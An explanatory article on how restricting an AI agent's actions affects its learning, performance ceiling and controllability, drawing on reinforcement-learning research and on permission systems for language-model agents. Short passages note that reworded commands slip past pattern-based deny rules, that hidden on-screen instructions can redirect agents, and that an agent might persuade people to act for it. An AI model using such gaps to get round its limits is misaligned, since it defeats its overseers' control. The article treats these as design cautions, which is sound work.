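# Does restricting an agent's actions trade capability for controllability?

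## What an action repertoire is and how designers restrict it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, usually in pursuit of a goal. Its action repertoire is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take at each step. A robot arm might apply torques at its joints, a program that plays a video game might press buttons, and an assistant built on a large language model (a system that generates text) might run commands, search the web and send messages. Designers usually limit the repertoire to some of the actions the environment would accept, sometimes so that the agent learns faster and sometimes so that the people responsible for it can control it. Whether control gained this way makes the agent less capable is disputed.

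### States, rewards and values

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a small example, a grid of cells divided into four rooms, with two hallway cells leading out of each room. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The agent receives a *reward* of 1 for reaching the goal cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other cell. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

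A reward that comes sooner counts for more. The *discount factor*, written γ and set to 0.9 in the rooms example, shrinks a reward by a tenth for every step of delay. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

If the floor were not slippery, a cell two moves from the goal would have a value of 0.81 under the best policy, and a cell ten moves away about 0.35.

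At the outset the agent knows none of these values. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each state s. After every step it moves that estimate a little way, by a fraction α, towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action open to it in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

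The agent must learn one estimate for each action in its repertoire in every state, and this formula takes the maximum over only those actions.

### Options

Primitive actions, such as up, down, left and right, are the smallest actions the environment accepts. People rarely plan at that level. A traveller who decides to visit a distant city does not plan the finger movements for phoning a taxi. Hierarchical reinforcement learning similarly lets agents decide in larger units. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes it as splitting the policy into a library of sub-policies, each governing a stretch of behaviour, and a mechanism that chooses when to use each one.

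The usual formal object for such a sub-policy is the option, which Sutton and colleagues defined by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which selects the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

An option for opening doors can start only where there is a door. The agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. The rooms example has eight hallway options, two per room. Each can start anywhere in its room, follows the shortest path to one of the room's two hallways, and ends once the agent has left the room. A primitive action is an option that lasts one step, so a repertoire can include both primitive actions and longer options. A higher-level policy picks an option and, in the simplest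 arrangement, waits until it ends before picking another. The policy may then make only a handful of decisions over hundreds of primitive steps.

Agents built on language models fit the same scheme, though some of the terms differ. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, model such an agent as a set of states, observations, memory, a policy and a space of tools, with the tools replacing the action set. But the language model usually arrives with its general training complete, and designers work on prompts, tools and workflow instead of training a policy for the task, as they once would have. A restriction on such an agent often takes effect only when the agent runs and has no influence on how it learned.

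### Four kinds of restriction

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to remove actions. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed how researchers and competitors had changed video game controls, and found that all the top participants in the Doom and Minecraft contests had modified them. Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous inputs, but the winner of one track gave the agent only six actions. Minecraft entrants often removed "sneak", which the task did not require, and "backward", because an untrained agent tends to alternate between forward and backward, jittering on the spot. Some held "attack" down permanently, which helped their agents learn to gather resources. Many also replaced smooth camera movement with turns of a fixed size, which had to be small enough for the agent to aim precisely but large enough for it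 to face its target without taking many steps. These changes require knowledge of the game, and a designer who guesses wrong removes something the agent needed.

A designer can also replace primitive actions with options. This is a form of action abstraction, which means replacing primitive actions with fewer, larger or more meaningful ones. Sutton and colleagues tried the rooms example with three repertoires: the four primitive actions, the eight hallway options, and all twelve together. Only the second is a restriction, because it removes the primitive actions. The third gives the agent more choice than the primitive actions alone, although it offers the same ready-made skills as the second.

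Designers commonly restrict language-model agents to a fixed action list, a set of named tools defined in advance. The tools may be narrow, such as one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. Arunkumar and colleagues consider such predefined calls safer because their scope is restricted, but note that describing every tool in a rigid format and carrying information from one call to the next takes work. The other extreme, in their account, is an agent that works a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It can operate almost any program, but it is slow, brittle and more exposed to malicious instructions hidden in what appears on the screen.

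Finally, designers can keep an action in the repertoire but add a rule that forbids it under particular conditions. Game-playing agents commonly use an action mask, which removes actions before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) explains that the mask depends on the current state and enters the calculation of the action probabilities, so the agent never executes a move that is invalid at that moment. The common alternative is to let the agent try the move and give it a negative reward. In safety work, the equivalent of a mask is a shield, which checks each action against a safety rule and removes or replaces the unsafe ones.

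For language-model agents, the rules are a permission policy that sets which tool calls the agent may make freely, which need a person's approval, and which it may never make. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, the software checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Deny rules can either remove an action or block it when the model attempts it. A deny rule for `Bash`, the tool for typing commands to the operating system, removes the tool from the model's input. A deny rule for `Bash(rm *)`, where `rm` is the command that deletes files, leaves the tool in place but refuses matching commands. The surrounding software enforces both kinds of rule. A sentence in the prompt asking the model not to delete files may influence what it attempts, but does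 not change what the software permits, so it does not restrict the repertoire.

### A short list is not a short reach

The people in charge of an agent usually care about its reachable outcomes, which are the states of the world it can bring about by some sequence of its allowed actions. Counting the actions that remain can understate or overstate how much a restriction reduces these outcomes.

In one of their Doom experiments, Kanervisto and colleagues left the agent only three buttons, for moving forward, turning left and attacking. The agent can still face right by turning most of the way round to the left, so the restriction slows the agent but doesn't close off any part of the maze. By contrast, the eight hallway options outnumber the four primitive actions, but no sequence of them lets the agent head for a cell in the middle of a room.

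The gap widens the longer an agent operates. An agent with only two actions can produce more than a billion different sequences in thirty steps. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) bases a regulatory proposal on this point. It argues that a combination of a few actions may remain about as safe as each action alone, but nobody can be certain of that for an optimised sequence of thousands or millions of actions.

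The extreme case is an agent whose only tool is "execute code". Its action list has one entry, but it can do nearly anything that its computer account can do. Companies now market this arrangement as a convenience. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes one such design in its guide *Code Mode MCP server patterns*. The model sees a single tool named `code` and uses it to run a short program that can call every tool behind it. Carey, in *Code Mode*, a post on the company's blog, describes a related design with two tools, one for searching and one for executing. Together they give the model access to more than 2,500 operations on Cloudflare's services, the same access it would have with a separate tool for each operation. Describing the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads, while describing a separate tool for every operation would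 take 1.17 million.

Carey's design instead limits the agent's reach through the permissions the user grants when connecting it and through a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts the agent's code can access. Cloudflare warns developers that running code this way does not replace authorization.

Blocking rules have a similar weakness when they work on the wording of a command. Anthropic cautions that a rule against commands beginning with `git push`, which publishes code to a shared repository, does not catch the same operation written as `git -C . push`. Such a rule covers the form that the model usually produces and is not a security boundary. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code contrasts this with a sandbox, where the operating system enforces limits on a command and any programs it starts, regardless of what the command does.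 Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce any permission system to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Even good limits on what an agent can touch do not cover what other people might do for it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, raises the possibility that an agent allowed to send email could persuade someone to do what it may not do itself.

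### What capability and controllability consist of

"Capability" covers several quantities, and a restriction can raise some while lowering others. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical agents as trading off performance, the experience they need, and computation. Three similar measures apply to restrictions in general. Learning speed is how much experience the agent needs to reach a given standard. The performance ceiling is the best result that any policy could achieve with the allowed actions. Resource use is the computation, tokens, time and money that the agent uses on a task, including time spent waiting for approval.

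The ceiling is different from the score an agent attains. Removing actions can never raise the ceiling, since any behaviour possible with the smaller repertoire was possible with the larger one. But an agent with limited training may finish far below its ceiling, so a restriction can lower the ceiling and still raise the score. The learning curves that Kanervisto and colleagues plotted show how fast an agent improves and how high it scores, but not its ceiling.

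Controllability is how well people can predict, inspect, prevent and stop what an agent does. Prediction happens before the agent runs. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tested a cloud troubleshooting agent separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning; good results on each don't show whether the agent will combine them reliably. Inspection means following what the agent is doing or has done, and it depends a good deal on the choice of actions. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a robot's log is much easier to understand if it lists actions such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than if it lists joint forces. Prevention means refusing an action or holding it until a person approves. To stop an agent, people may revoke a particular power, such as access to a bank account, or shut the whole agent down, which can leave work half done,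 such as a meeting for five people with only two invitations sent.

These four abilities do not always increase together either. Someone who approves a single call to a code tool approves a whole program, which may make dozens of further calls. The person has not blocked any specific operation and may have inspected very little. This is why Cloudflare tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals behind the code tool, where each operation takes effect.

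OpenAI treats it as obvious that designers must balance the safety gained from restricting an agent's actions against a loss of capability and usefulness. The question is whether more control has to mean less capability. Answering it requires knowing how restricting the repertoire changes the agent's learning speed, performance ceiling and running cost on a given task, and how much better people can then predict, inspect, prevent and stop what the agent does. Informed people disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Someone training a game-player from scratch may find that a shorter list of actions speeds up learning, while someone deploying an already capable language model may find that it can no longer finish some tasks. They also disagree about how much a given restriction limits what the agent can bring about, rather than just making it take more steps.

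## Why fewer or larger actions can speed up learning

An untrained agent must find a reward at least once, then work out which actions led to it. Researchers call these problems exploration and credit assignment. Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018), in *Learning Abstract Options*, gave them as the two main reasons for using options, and textbooks still do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts flat agents, which choose a primitive action at every step, with hierarchical agents on both problems. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds the hope that skills learned in one task will help in another.

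### Finding a reward and tracing it back

Suppose an agent has four moves to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of ten moves earns a reward. An agent choosing at random needs 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) attempts on average to find that sequence. If the designer knows that the sequence uses only two of the four moves and removes the others, the agent needs 2¹⁰ (1,024) attempts on average. If the designer instead replaces the moves with four options, each a run of five moves, and two of these make up the sequence, the agent has to make only two correct choices and needs 4² (16) attempts on average.

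Credit assignment starts after the first success. The Q-learning update passes information about the reward back by one choice at a time, so at first only the last move before the reward looks any better than before. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse a simplified learner that sweeps through every state and fully replaces each old estimate with the new one. They prove that a state gets its correct value after as many sweeps as there are choices on the shortest route from it to the goal. An option that lasts k steps carries the information back k steps at once, because its update covers the whole run:

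Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Larger actions can greatly reduce the number of choices an agent makes. A controller that acts every 0.03 seconds makes more than 300 choices in ten seconds, while an agent using one-second skills makes ten.

However, each sweep has to cover every action in every state, so adding actions makes each sweep take more computation. Li and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of actions multiplied by the average number of choices needed to reach the goal. Here are both calculations for the ten-move example, including cases where the designer adds options without removing any actions.

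| Repertoire | Attempts per random success | Actions × choices |
|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| Two moves, both useful | 1,024 | 20 |
| Four options that fit the task | 16 | 8 |
| Four moves plus four options that fit | about 64 | 16 |
| Four moves plus four options that do not fit | 1,073,741,824 | 80 |
| Any repertoire that lacks an essential move | never succeeds | – |

An agent can get most of the benefit of switching entirely to good options by adding them to its existing actions. Adding bad options makes the search about a thousand times longer, even though the agent can still do everything it could before.

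Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a two-level agent on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state. A move to the left always works, while a move to the right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth and 0.01 otherwise. An agent moving at random reaches the sixth state about once in 121 episodes, and ordinary Q-learning converged on the 0.01 reward. The two-level agent, which picked a state to aim for and then chose left or right to get there, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, since even an agent that always tries to go right usually slips back. But the two-level agent received an extra reward whenever it reached the state it was aiming for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect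 of larger actions.

### Separating the explanations

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested options in the four-room environment that Sutton and colleagues had used, averaging each experiment over 50 runs. In one experiment, an agent learned normally for 20 episodes and then acquired four options, one for walking to each doorway. It learned the routes by experience replay, which means storing past steps and applying the learning update to them again. This agent improved sharply over plain Q-learning. Another agent created no options but replayed its stored steps with the same number of updates, and it improved just as much. Jong and colleagues suggested that many earlier experiments on options might have shown only the value of replay.

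In another experiment, an agent had perfect doorway options from the first episode and could use them anywhere. It did worse than an agent with no options. Every doorway is at least five steps from the goal, and an agent that has never found the goal chooses at random. Each time it picked an option in the goal's room, it walked to a doorway and lost its progress. One fix was to withhold the options for 20 episodes, by which time the agent had a rough idea of where the goal was. Another was to make them unavailable in the goal's room. Both changes restrict the agent's ready-made skills but not its primitive moves.

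Even after experience replay became standard for both flat and hierarchical agents, hierarchical agents did far better on some hard tasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why, using a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In AntMaze, the ant must walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it must first push a block out of its way, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it must push a small block to a target. The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps and averaged the results over five random seeds. Flat agents made almost no progress. The best hierarchical agent, HIRO, performed well by splitting the work between two levels. Every ten steps, the higher level picked a position to head for, and the lower level chose the joint torques to get there.

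Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations:

- **Longer actions in training.** One high-level choice covers ten steps, so information about rewards has fewer choices to travel back through.
- **Longer actions in exploration.** An agent that keeps to one course for ten steps wanders further than one that changes its mind at every step.
- **Meaningful actions in training.** The value of heading for a place may be easier to learn than the value of a joint torque.
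- **Meaningful actions in exploration.** Random destinations take the robot to more varied places than random torques do.

The first experiments varied the length of the high-level actions separately for training and for exploration. In training, any length above one step was enough to get the benefit, which was largest in AntMaze and AntPush. In exploration, longer actions tended to do better in every task except AntMaze, where length had no effect. But a hierarchical agent that picked a new destination at every step often made some progress, so length alone could not explain the advantage of hierarchical agents.

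The next experiment separated exploration from training. The researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical agent. The shadow agent learned the values of joint torques directly, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. If high-level actions made the learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen well behind even with good data. As long as each update used the rewards from several steps (three worked best), it did about as well as the hierarchical agent, apart from a slight drop in AntMaze. Multi-step rewards speed up credit assignment without options, but a flat agent that used them without the hierarchical agent's experience still made almost no progress.

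Exploration was the remaining explanation, and Nachum and colleagues built two flat agents to test it. The first, Explore & Exploit, had one policy that pursued the reward and another that moved the agent to random positions. Every few steps it picked one of the two at random, and it chose the reward-seeking policy four times out of five. The second, Switching Ensemble, switched at random among five policies that all pursued the reward. Each agent matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did worse in AntPush.

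So most of the benefit came from exploration, through both longer and more meaningful actions. Longer actions helped training only by bringing in multi-step rewards, and more meaningful actions had a negligible effect on training. The flat agents that caught up could choose any joint torque at every step, so they sped up learning without any restriction. But these results come from one robot and a few designs. The researchers also supplied x–y positions as the goals because these suit the tasks, and they did not test whether skills carry over to new tasks, where a hierarchy might help more.

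### Removing buttons, game by game

Kanervisto and colleagues tested the removal of actions directly, by training agents on the same games with different sets of buttons.

| Environment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy task: steer to a goal on a flat surface | With and without moving backward and sideways | Learning slowed as buttons increased |
| Six Atari games | Only the buttons a game uses, or all 18 | No clear difference overall; the full set did better in *Enduro* |
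| Doom, three scenarios | Four sets, from the bare minimum to full movement | More buttons gave better results in the harder scenarios |
| Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game | With and without moving backward and sideways | "Backward" slowed learning; other buttons made little difference |
| StarCraft II: gathering minerals and gas, building marines | All actions, a mask, or a mask plus only the necessary actions | Both restrictions helped |
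| StarCraft II: collecting mineral shards, defeating roaches | The same three | No improvement from either |

The gains were largest where the action list was enormous. StarCraft II has hundreds of basic actions, and some combine with screen positions and other details in millions of ways. When the researchers left only the necessary actions, agents scored higher in the two economic tasks before they had learned anything. In the gathering task they then reached the same final score with less experience. In the marine task their final score was also higher, and the mask alone was crucial for learning. The mask removes only actions the game would have ignored, whereas a safety shield may block moves that would have worked.

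Doom is a counterexample, because agents that could also move sideways and backward did better despite having more actions to choose from. Those moves are useful in a maze or a fight. The result in *Enduro* is harder to explain, because agents with the extra Atari buttons scored higher even though those buttons do nothing new in that game.

How much an extra button hurts learning also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Kanervisto and colleagues added useless buttons to the toy task, and agents that picked one action from a single list coped worse than agents that decided separately whether to press each button. Simplifying a control could matter more than removing one. The Doom agents learned only the easiest scenario when they had smooth mouse movement instead of fixed turns. These results are averages of ten runs for the toy task and Doom but only three for Obstacle Tower, so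 small differences in Obstacle Tower mean little.

### What theory proves about good options

Theorists often measure learning speed by regret, the reward that an agent loses while it learns, compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, compared upper limits on regret for one type of algorithm with and without options. For the flat agent the limit grows in proportion to

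D · S · √(A · T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D, the diameter, is the expected travel time by the best route between the two states that are furthest apart.

Options help because the agent makes fewer decisions in the same number of steps. They can also hurt, because an agent that moves in long strides may find it harder to stop at a particular state, which increases the diameter. If options last τ steps on average and never more than L, and the diameter with options is D′, then over a long run the ratio of the two limits is at most

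(D′√S + L) / (D√S) × 1/√τ

A ratio below 1 favours options if three conditions hold. The options must still allow the best possible average reward, or the agent will keep losing a little reward at every step, however long it learns. There must be no more options than there were primitive actions, and every option must have a maximum length. Without a maximum, the advantage disappears in the long run, and Fruit and Lazaric left open whether this is a limitation of options or of their proof.

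Fruit and Lazaric use the example of a square grid, d cells on each side, where the agent must find its way to a target. They replace the four primitive moves with four options, each of which carries the agent up to m cells in one direction and may stop after any step. The agent still has four choices, so any gain comes from how it explores. They find that the best m is roughly the square root of d. On a grid with 400 cells to a side, their approximation puts the limit on regret at no more than about 62% of the limit for an agent using only primitive moves when options run for up to eight steps. When options run for up to thirty steps, the approximation no longer shows any improvement. In their simulations on smaller grids, regret also falls as options lengthen, then rises until the agent would have done better without them.

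A small change to the options, making each one move exactly m cells, removes the guarantee. The agent can still reach the target as quickly as before, but it may be able to reach a neighboring cell only by going to the target and restarting at a random location. The diameter grows by a factor of about m², and no choice of m satisfies the condition for an improvement. A set of options can therefore preserve the best achievable performance and still slow down learning.

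In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) attribute the gain to repetition instead. They imagine a robot collecting rubbish in a building with many rooms of a few types. An agent that knows which rooms are alike can learn each type once. M√K then replaces the number of states in the limit on regret, where M is the size of the largest room, counting its exits, and K is the number of types. With 100 rooms of 20 cells each (2,000 cells in total), five types of room and an M of 25, M√K is about 56, so the limit falls to about a thirty-sixth of its former value.

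The agent keeps every primitive action, so this result requires no restriction. However, the agent must know beforehand the boundaries between rooms and which rooms are equivalent. Wen and colleagues also show that planning with a few options per room can greatly reduce computation, though regret increases somewhat if the options are imperfect.

Li and colleagues find that, in predictable environments with a reward only at the goal, whether adding skills helps depends on whether solutions are compressible, meaning that the same sequences of moves recur in many of them. When solutions look like random sequences, a skill rarely fits into one. They prove that in some environments adding any set of fixed move sequences makes exploration harder, and that in some it makes learning from experience harder. Skills can also help exploration while hindering learning from experience, which agrees with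 what Nachum and colleagues saw in the ant tasks.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on two grid worlds, a sliding-tile puzzle and a 2×2 Rubik's cube, comparing each with 31 versions that had extra move sequences, or skills. The best improvement was smaller when the solutions were less compressible. This may partly explain why, as they point out, most of the major successes of reinforcement learning, including superhuman play across all the Atari games, did not use skills.

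### Adding actions or taking them away

Removing actions can help an agent learn faster when it explores optimistically, but adding options cannot. An optimistic agent treats whatever it has not tried as excellent until experience shows otherwise, and many algorithms with proven guarantees, including Fruit and Lazaric's, work this way. Jong and colleagues ran three optimistic agents in the four rooms. One had no options, one learned its doorway options as it went, and one had perfect options from the start, including one that led straight to the goal. All three learned at the same speed because, even with a good option available, each agent had to try every inferior action often enough to find out that it was inferior.

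Removing actions can speed up learning because the agent no longer spends time trying them. In another experiment, with an agent that wasn't optimistic, Jong and colleagues removed the primitive moves everywhere except in the goal's room, where they removed the options instead. The agent learned very quickly. Its options could leave it in only four states and its primitive moves in only 24, whereas the other agents had 104 states to explore. However, the designers had to know which room held the goal, and the agent learned only about as fast as the earlier agent that kept all its primitive moves and lost only the options in that room. By Jong and colleagues' argument, removal would have a clear advantage only for an optimistic agent.

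Most of the speed-up is possible without removing actions. Designers can add good options and keep the primitive actions, and in the ant tasks better exploration gave most of the benefit even without options. Removing actions helps more when there are so many that random choices are nearly always useless, as in StarCraft II, or when the algorithm has to try every action. Even then, the removal can be temporary. Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to begin with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, to restore others if it needs them to do better.

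These experiments date from 2008 to 2024 and concern agents that learn a task from scratch, mostly in small or simulated worlds. Klissarov and colleagues take the same position in their 2025 overview. A hierarchy can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether it suits the task, and an agent that has to discover the hierarchy itself uses computation, and perhaps experience, to do so. A designer who restricts an agent to control it must usually keep the restriction after training, when faster learning is no longer a benefit.

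## How a fixed set of actions limits the best possible performance

A restriction that stays in force after training lowers an agent's best possible performance on a task only if the best way of doing the task depends on a missing action. In that case, further training can't make up for the loss. Otherwise, the agent loses nothing, however many actions are missing.

### Why removing actions cannot raise the ceiling

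Call the full repertoire A, and call the part of it that a designer keeps B. Every policy that uses only B is also available to an agent with all of A, so:

V*_B(s) ≤ V*_A(s) for every state s

Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for that repertoire. The two sides are equal if some best policy uses only the actions in B. Suppose a robot turns 90 degrees at a time and can reach its goal by turning right and taking one step forward. Without the right turn, it has to make three left turns before stepping forward, so it arrives after four actions instead of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay lowers the value of its position by 19%. If the goal is straight ahead, removing the right turn doesn't change the value.

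Adding options does not raise the ceiling either because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy.

For an agent that has learned a policy π using only B, the gap between its value and the best possible value has two parts:

V*_A − V^π = (V*_A − V*_B) + (V*_B − V^π)

Restricting the actions lowers the best possible performance from V*_A to V*_B, and training cannot recover that loss. Imperfect learning causes a further loss, V*_B − V^π, which a shorter list of actions can reduce by making exploration easier. Suppose the best possible score in a game is 100, and an agent with every action reaches 60 in the training time available. If a shorter list lowers the best possible score to 85 but lets the agent reach 75 in the same time, the restriction has raised its actual score by 15 points. With enough extra training, the agent with every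 action could still overtake the restricted agent.

The inequality holds for one agent in an environment that does not change when the designer changes the agent's available actions. When several agents interact, the others may respond to the restriction itself. For example, two delivery robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both. If both drive on, they collide and each loses 10 points. If only one gives way, it gains 1 point and the other gains 5. If both give way, neither gains anything. If one robot cannot give way and the other knows this, the other does best to give way, since gaining 1 point is better than losing 10. The restricted robot then gains 5 points, which it could not have counted on if it had both actions available.

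Restricting a robot's actions can help it when another robot is part of its environment and behaves differently because of the restriction. Game theorists call this commitment. The advantage disappears if the other robot doesn't know about the restriction, and two robots with the same restriction will collide.

### Adding options or replacing primitive actions

A designer who has a set of good options can add them to the primitive actions or replace the primitive actions with them. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) compared the two approaches on a simulated maze of 121 cells divided into 11 rooms. A robot receives a penalty for every step until it reaches the goal. The penalty is larger in some cells, and some moves don't have the intended result. The robot has nothing to learn, because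 its planning program is given the penalties and probabilities. The program calculates the best policy by updating the value of each state in repeated sweeps until the values settle.

Each option in the maze is a policy for a single room and runs until the robot leaves that room. Every room has one option for each way out, plus one for staying inside. Hauskrecht and colleagues timed an average sweep with three repertoires:

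| Repertoire | Seconds per sweep | Is the best policy still available? |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive moves only | 0.045 | Yes |
| Primitive moves plus options | 0.12 | Yes |
| Options only | 0.019 | Not necessarily |

Adding options to the primitive moves made each sweep take almost three times as long because there were more choices. Replacing the primitive moves with options made each sweep more than twice as fast, because there were fewer choices and the program could ignore the inside of each room. A robot that commits to an option makes decisions only at the borders between rooms.

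The larger repertoire can still save time overall if it needs fewer sweeps. In this maze, that depended on the starting estimates. Compared with using primitive moves alone, adding options made the values settle faster when the program began by overestimating the costs, but slower when it began by underestimating them. Each update keeps the choice with the lowest estimated cost, so extra choices can only help an underestimate persist. Jong and colleagues similarly found that optimistic learners gained nothing from added options.

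Using only options, the program quickly found nearly optimal policies in this maze. Nothing guaranteed that result, so Hauskrecht and colleagues also worked out how much performance could be lost.

### How large the loss can be

The best way to behave in a room depends on how good it is to leave by each exit. Hauskrecht and colleagues therefore assign an estimated value to every exit, then calculate the best policy inside the room given those estimates. That policy becomes an option. Their Theorem 1 covers the case in which every room has at least one option built from estimates that are within ε of the true values. An agent that uses only options then loses at most

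2εγ / (1 − γ)

compared with the best possible value, measured at the border cells where it makes its decisions. If every option lasts at least τ steps, the limit becomes

2εγ^τ / (1 − γ^τ)

With an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the first formula limits the loss to 2 × 0.1 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 3.8. If every option lasts at least ten steps, γ^τ is about 0.599 and the limit falls to about 0.30. An agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 20, so the two limits are 19% and about 1.5% of that value.

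Longer options help here because the agent makes fewer decisions. Each choice can reduce the return by up to 2ε, discounted to when the option ends, and the formulas add up these losses over an endless run. But the result depends on accurate exit values, and finding those exactly would already solve most of the problem.

One way to guarantee a small error is to build options for every plausible combination of exit values. To keep the error within 0.1, the values used for each exit can be at most 0.2 apart. If the true values might lie anywhere in a range of 20, each exit needs about 100 values, so a room with two exits needs about 10,000 options and a room with three needs about a million. Different combinations often lead to the same policy, and knowledge of the task can rule out many others, but building the remaining options can still be impractical.

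The simpler set in the maze experiments, with one option per exit and one for staying, has no such guarantee. If two exits are equally good, the robot should take whichever is nearer. But if it is following an option for leaving by the east door and slips towards the west door, it turns round and heads east again. The designer could add an option for leaving by the nearest door, but has to realise that it is needed.

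Hauskrecht and colleagues then tested whether options prepared in advance could be reused when the goal moved. They picked 25 random goals in each of three mazes. The program used primitive moves in the room with the new goal and only options everywhere else.

| Maze | Preparation time | Solving time per goal: primitive moves → options | Average expected cost: primitive moves → options | Goals needed to recover the preparation time |
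|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cells, 4 rooms | 5.52 s | 1.22 → 0.96 s | 5.96 → 6.01 | 22 |
| 66 cells, 7 rooms | 12.62 s | 2.61 → 2.04 s | 8.55 → 9.73 | 23 |
| 121 cells, 11 rooms | 24.47 s | 5.94 → 4.89 s | 9.96 → 10.72 | 24 |

In the largest maze, solving time fell by 18% and the expected cost of reaching the goal rose by 8%. The expected cost rose by 14% in the middle maze and barely changed in the smallest. The loss evidently depends on how well the options suit the layout, rather than simply growing with the maze. The preparation time is spent only once, whereas the extra travelling cost recurs on every trip. The trade might therefore suit someone who needs a quick answer whenever the goal moves, but not someone who solves the problem once and then follows the same route for years.

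### When each part is optimal but the whole is not

The best policy within a fixed hierarchy can be defined in two ways. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who developed an influential method of hierarchical reinforcement learning around 2000, distinguished hierarchical optimality from recursive optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that respects the hierarchy does better on the whole task. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it and regardless of what comes afterwards.

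Suppose a designer divides a robot's trip across a building into three subtasks: visit the charging dock, leave the room, and walk to the goal. The dock is two steps from the start, one step from the north door, and four steps from the south door. The goal is eight steps from the north door and three from the south door.

If the robot learns "leave the room" as a separate task, it will take the north door, because that is the quickest way out. The whole trip then takes 2 + 1 + 8 = 11 steps. This policy is recursively optimal, since no subtask, taken alone, could be done faster. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the south door, which makes leaving the room slower but shortens the whole trip to 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

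If the robot had enough charge to begin with, an unrestricted agent would do better than either. It could skip the dock, walk four steps from the start to the south door and reach the goal in seven steps in total. The hierarchy raises the minimum to nine, and only changing the hierarchy can remove those two extra steps. Training the parts separately adds two more, for a total of eleven. The designer can remove these last two by offering a separate option for each door, or by giving the subtask a value for each door, as Hauskrecht and colleagues do with their exit values.

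An advantage of recursive optimality is that skills can be reused in many tasks. A robot's skill for leaving a room as quickly as possible stays the same whatever the robot does next, while a skill tuned for one trip may be wrong for another.

### Trading performance for experience and computation

Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical agents as typically giving up some performance to learn from less experience. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor control involved, which may save it a lot of practice. But the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, whereas an agent that controlled its own joints could find the right movement.

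The trade-off can be drawn as a curve, illustrative rather than measured, showing the best performance an agent can reach with each amount of experience for a given computing budget. A larger budget moves the whole curve outwards, so the agent can perform better with the same experience or equally well with less. An agent can also save computation while acting by committing to a long option, a course of action that lasts many steps, but it may then respond too late if conditions change.

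Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off by having the agent discover its own options. The agent alternates between gathering experience, creating or refining options, and improving the policy that chooses among them. After meeting a stuck door, it might learn a new skill for stuck doors, which raises the limit its earlier skills had set on its performance. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one. Discovery makes most sense if the agent will face many related tasks, or if it can start from existing data or a language model. It also helps only while it continues or while the agent keeps its primitive actions. Once a designer freezes the set of options and removes all other actions, the best possible performance depends on what that set contains, even if the agent discovered the options itself.

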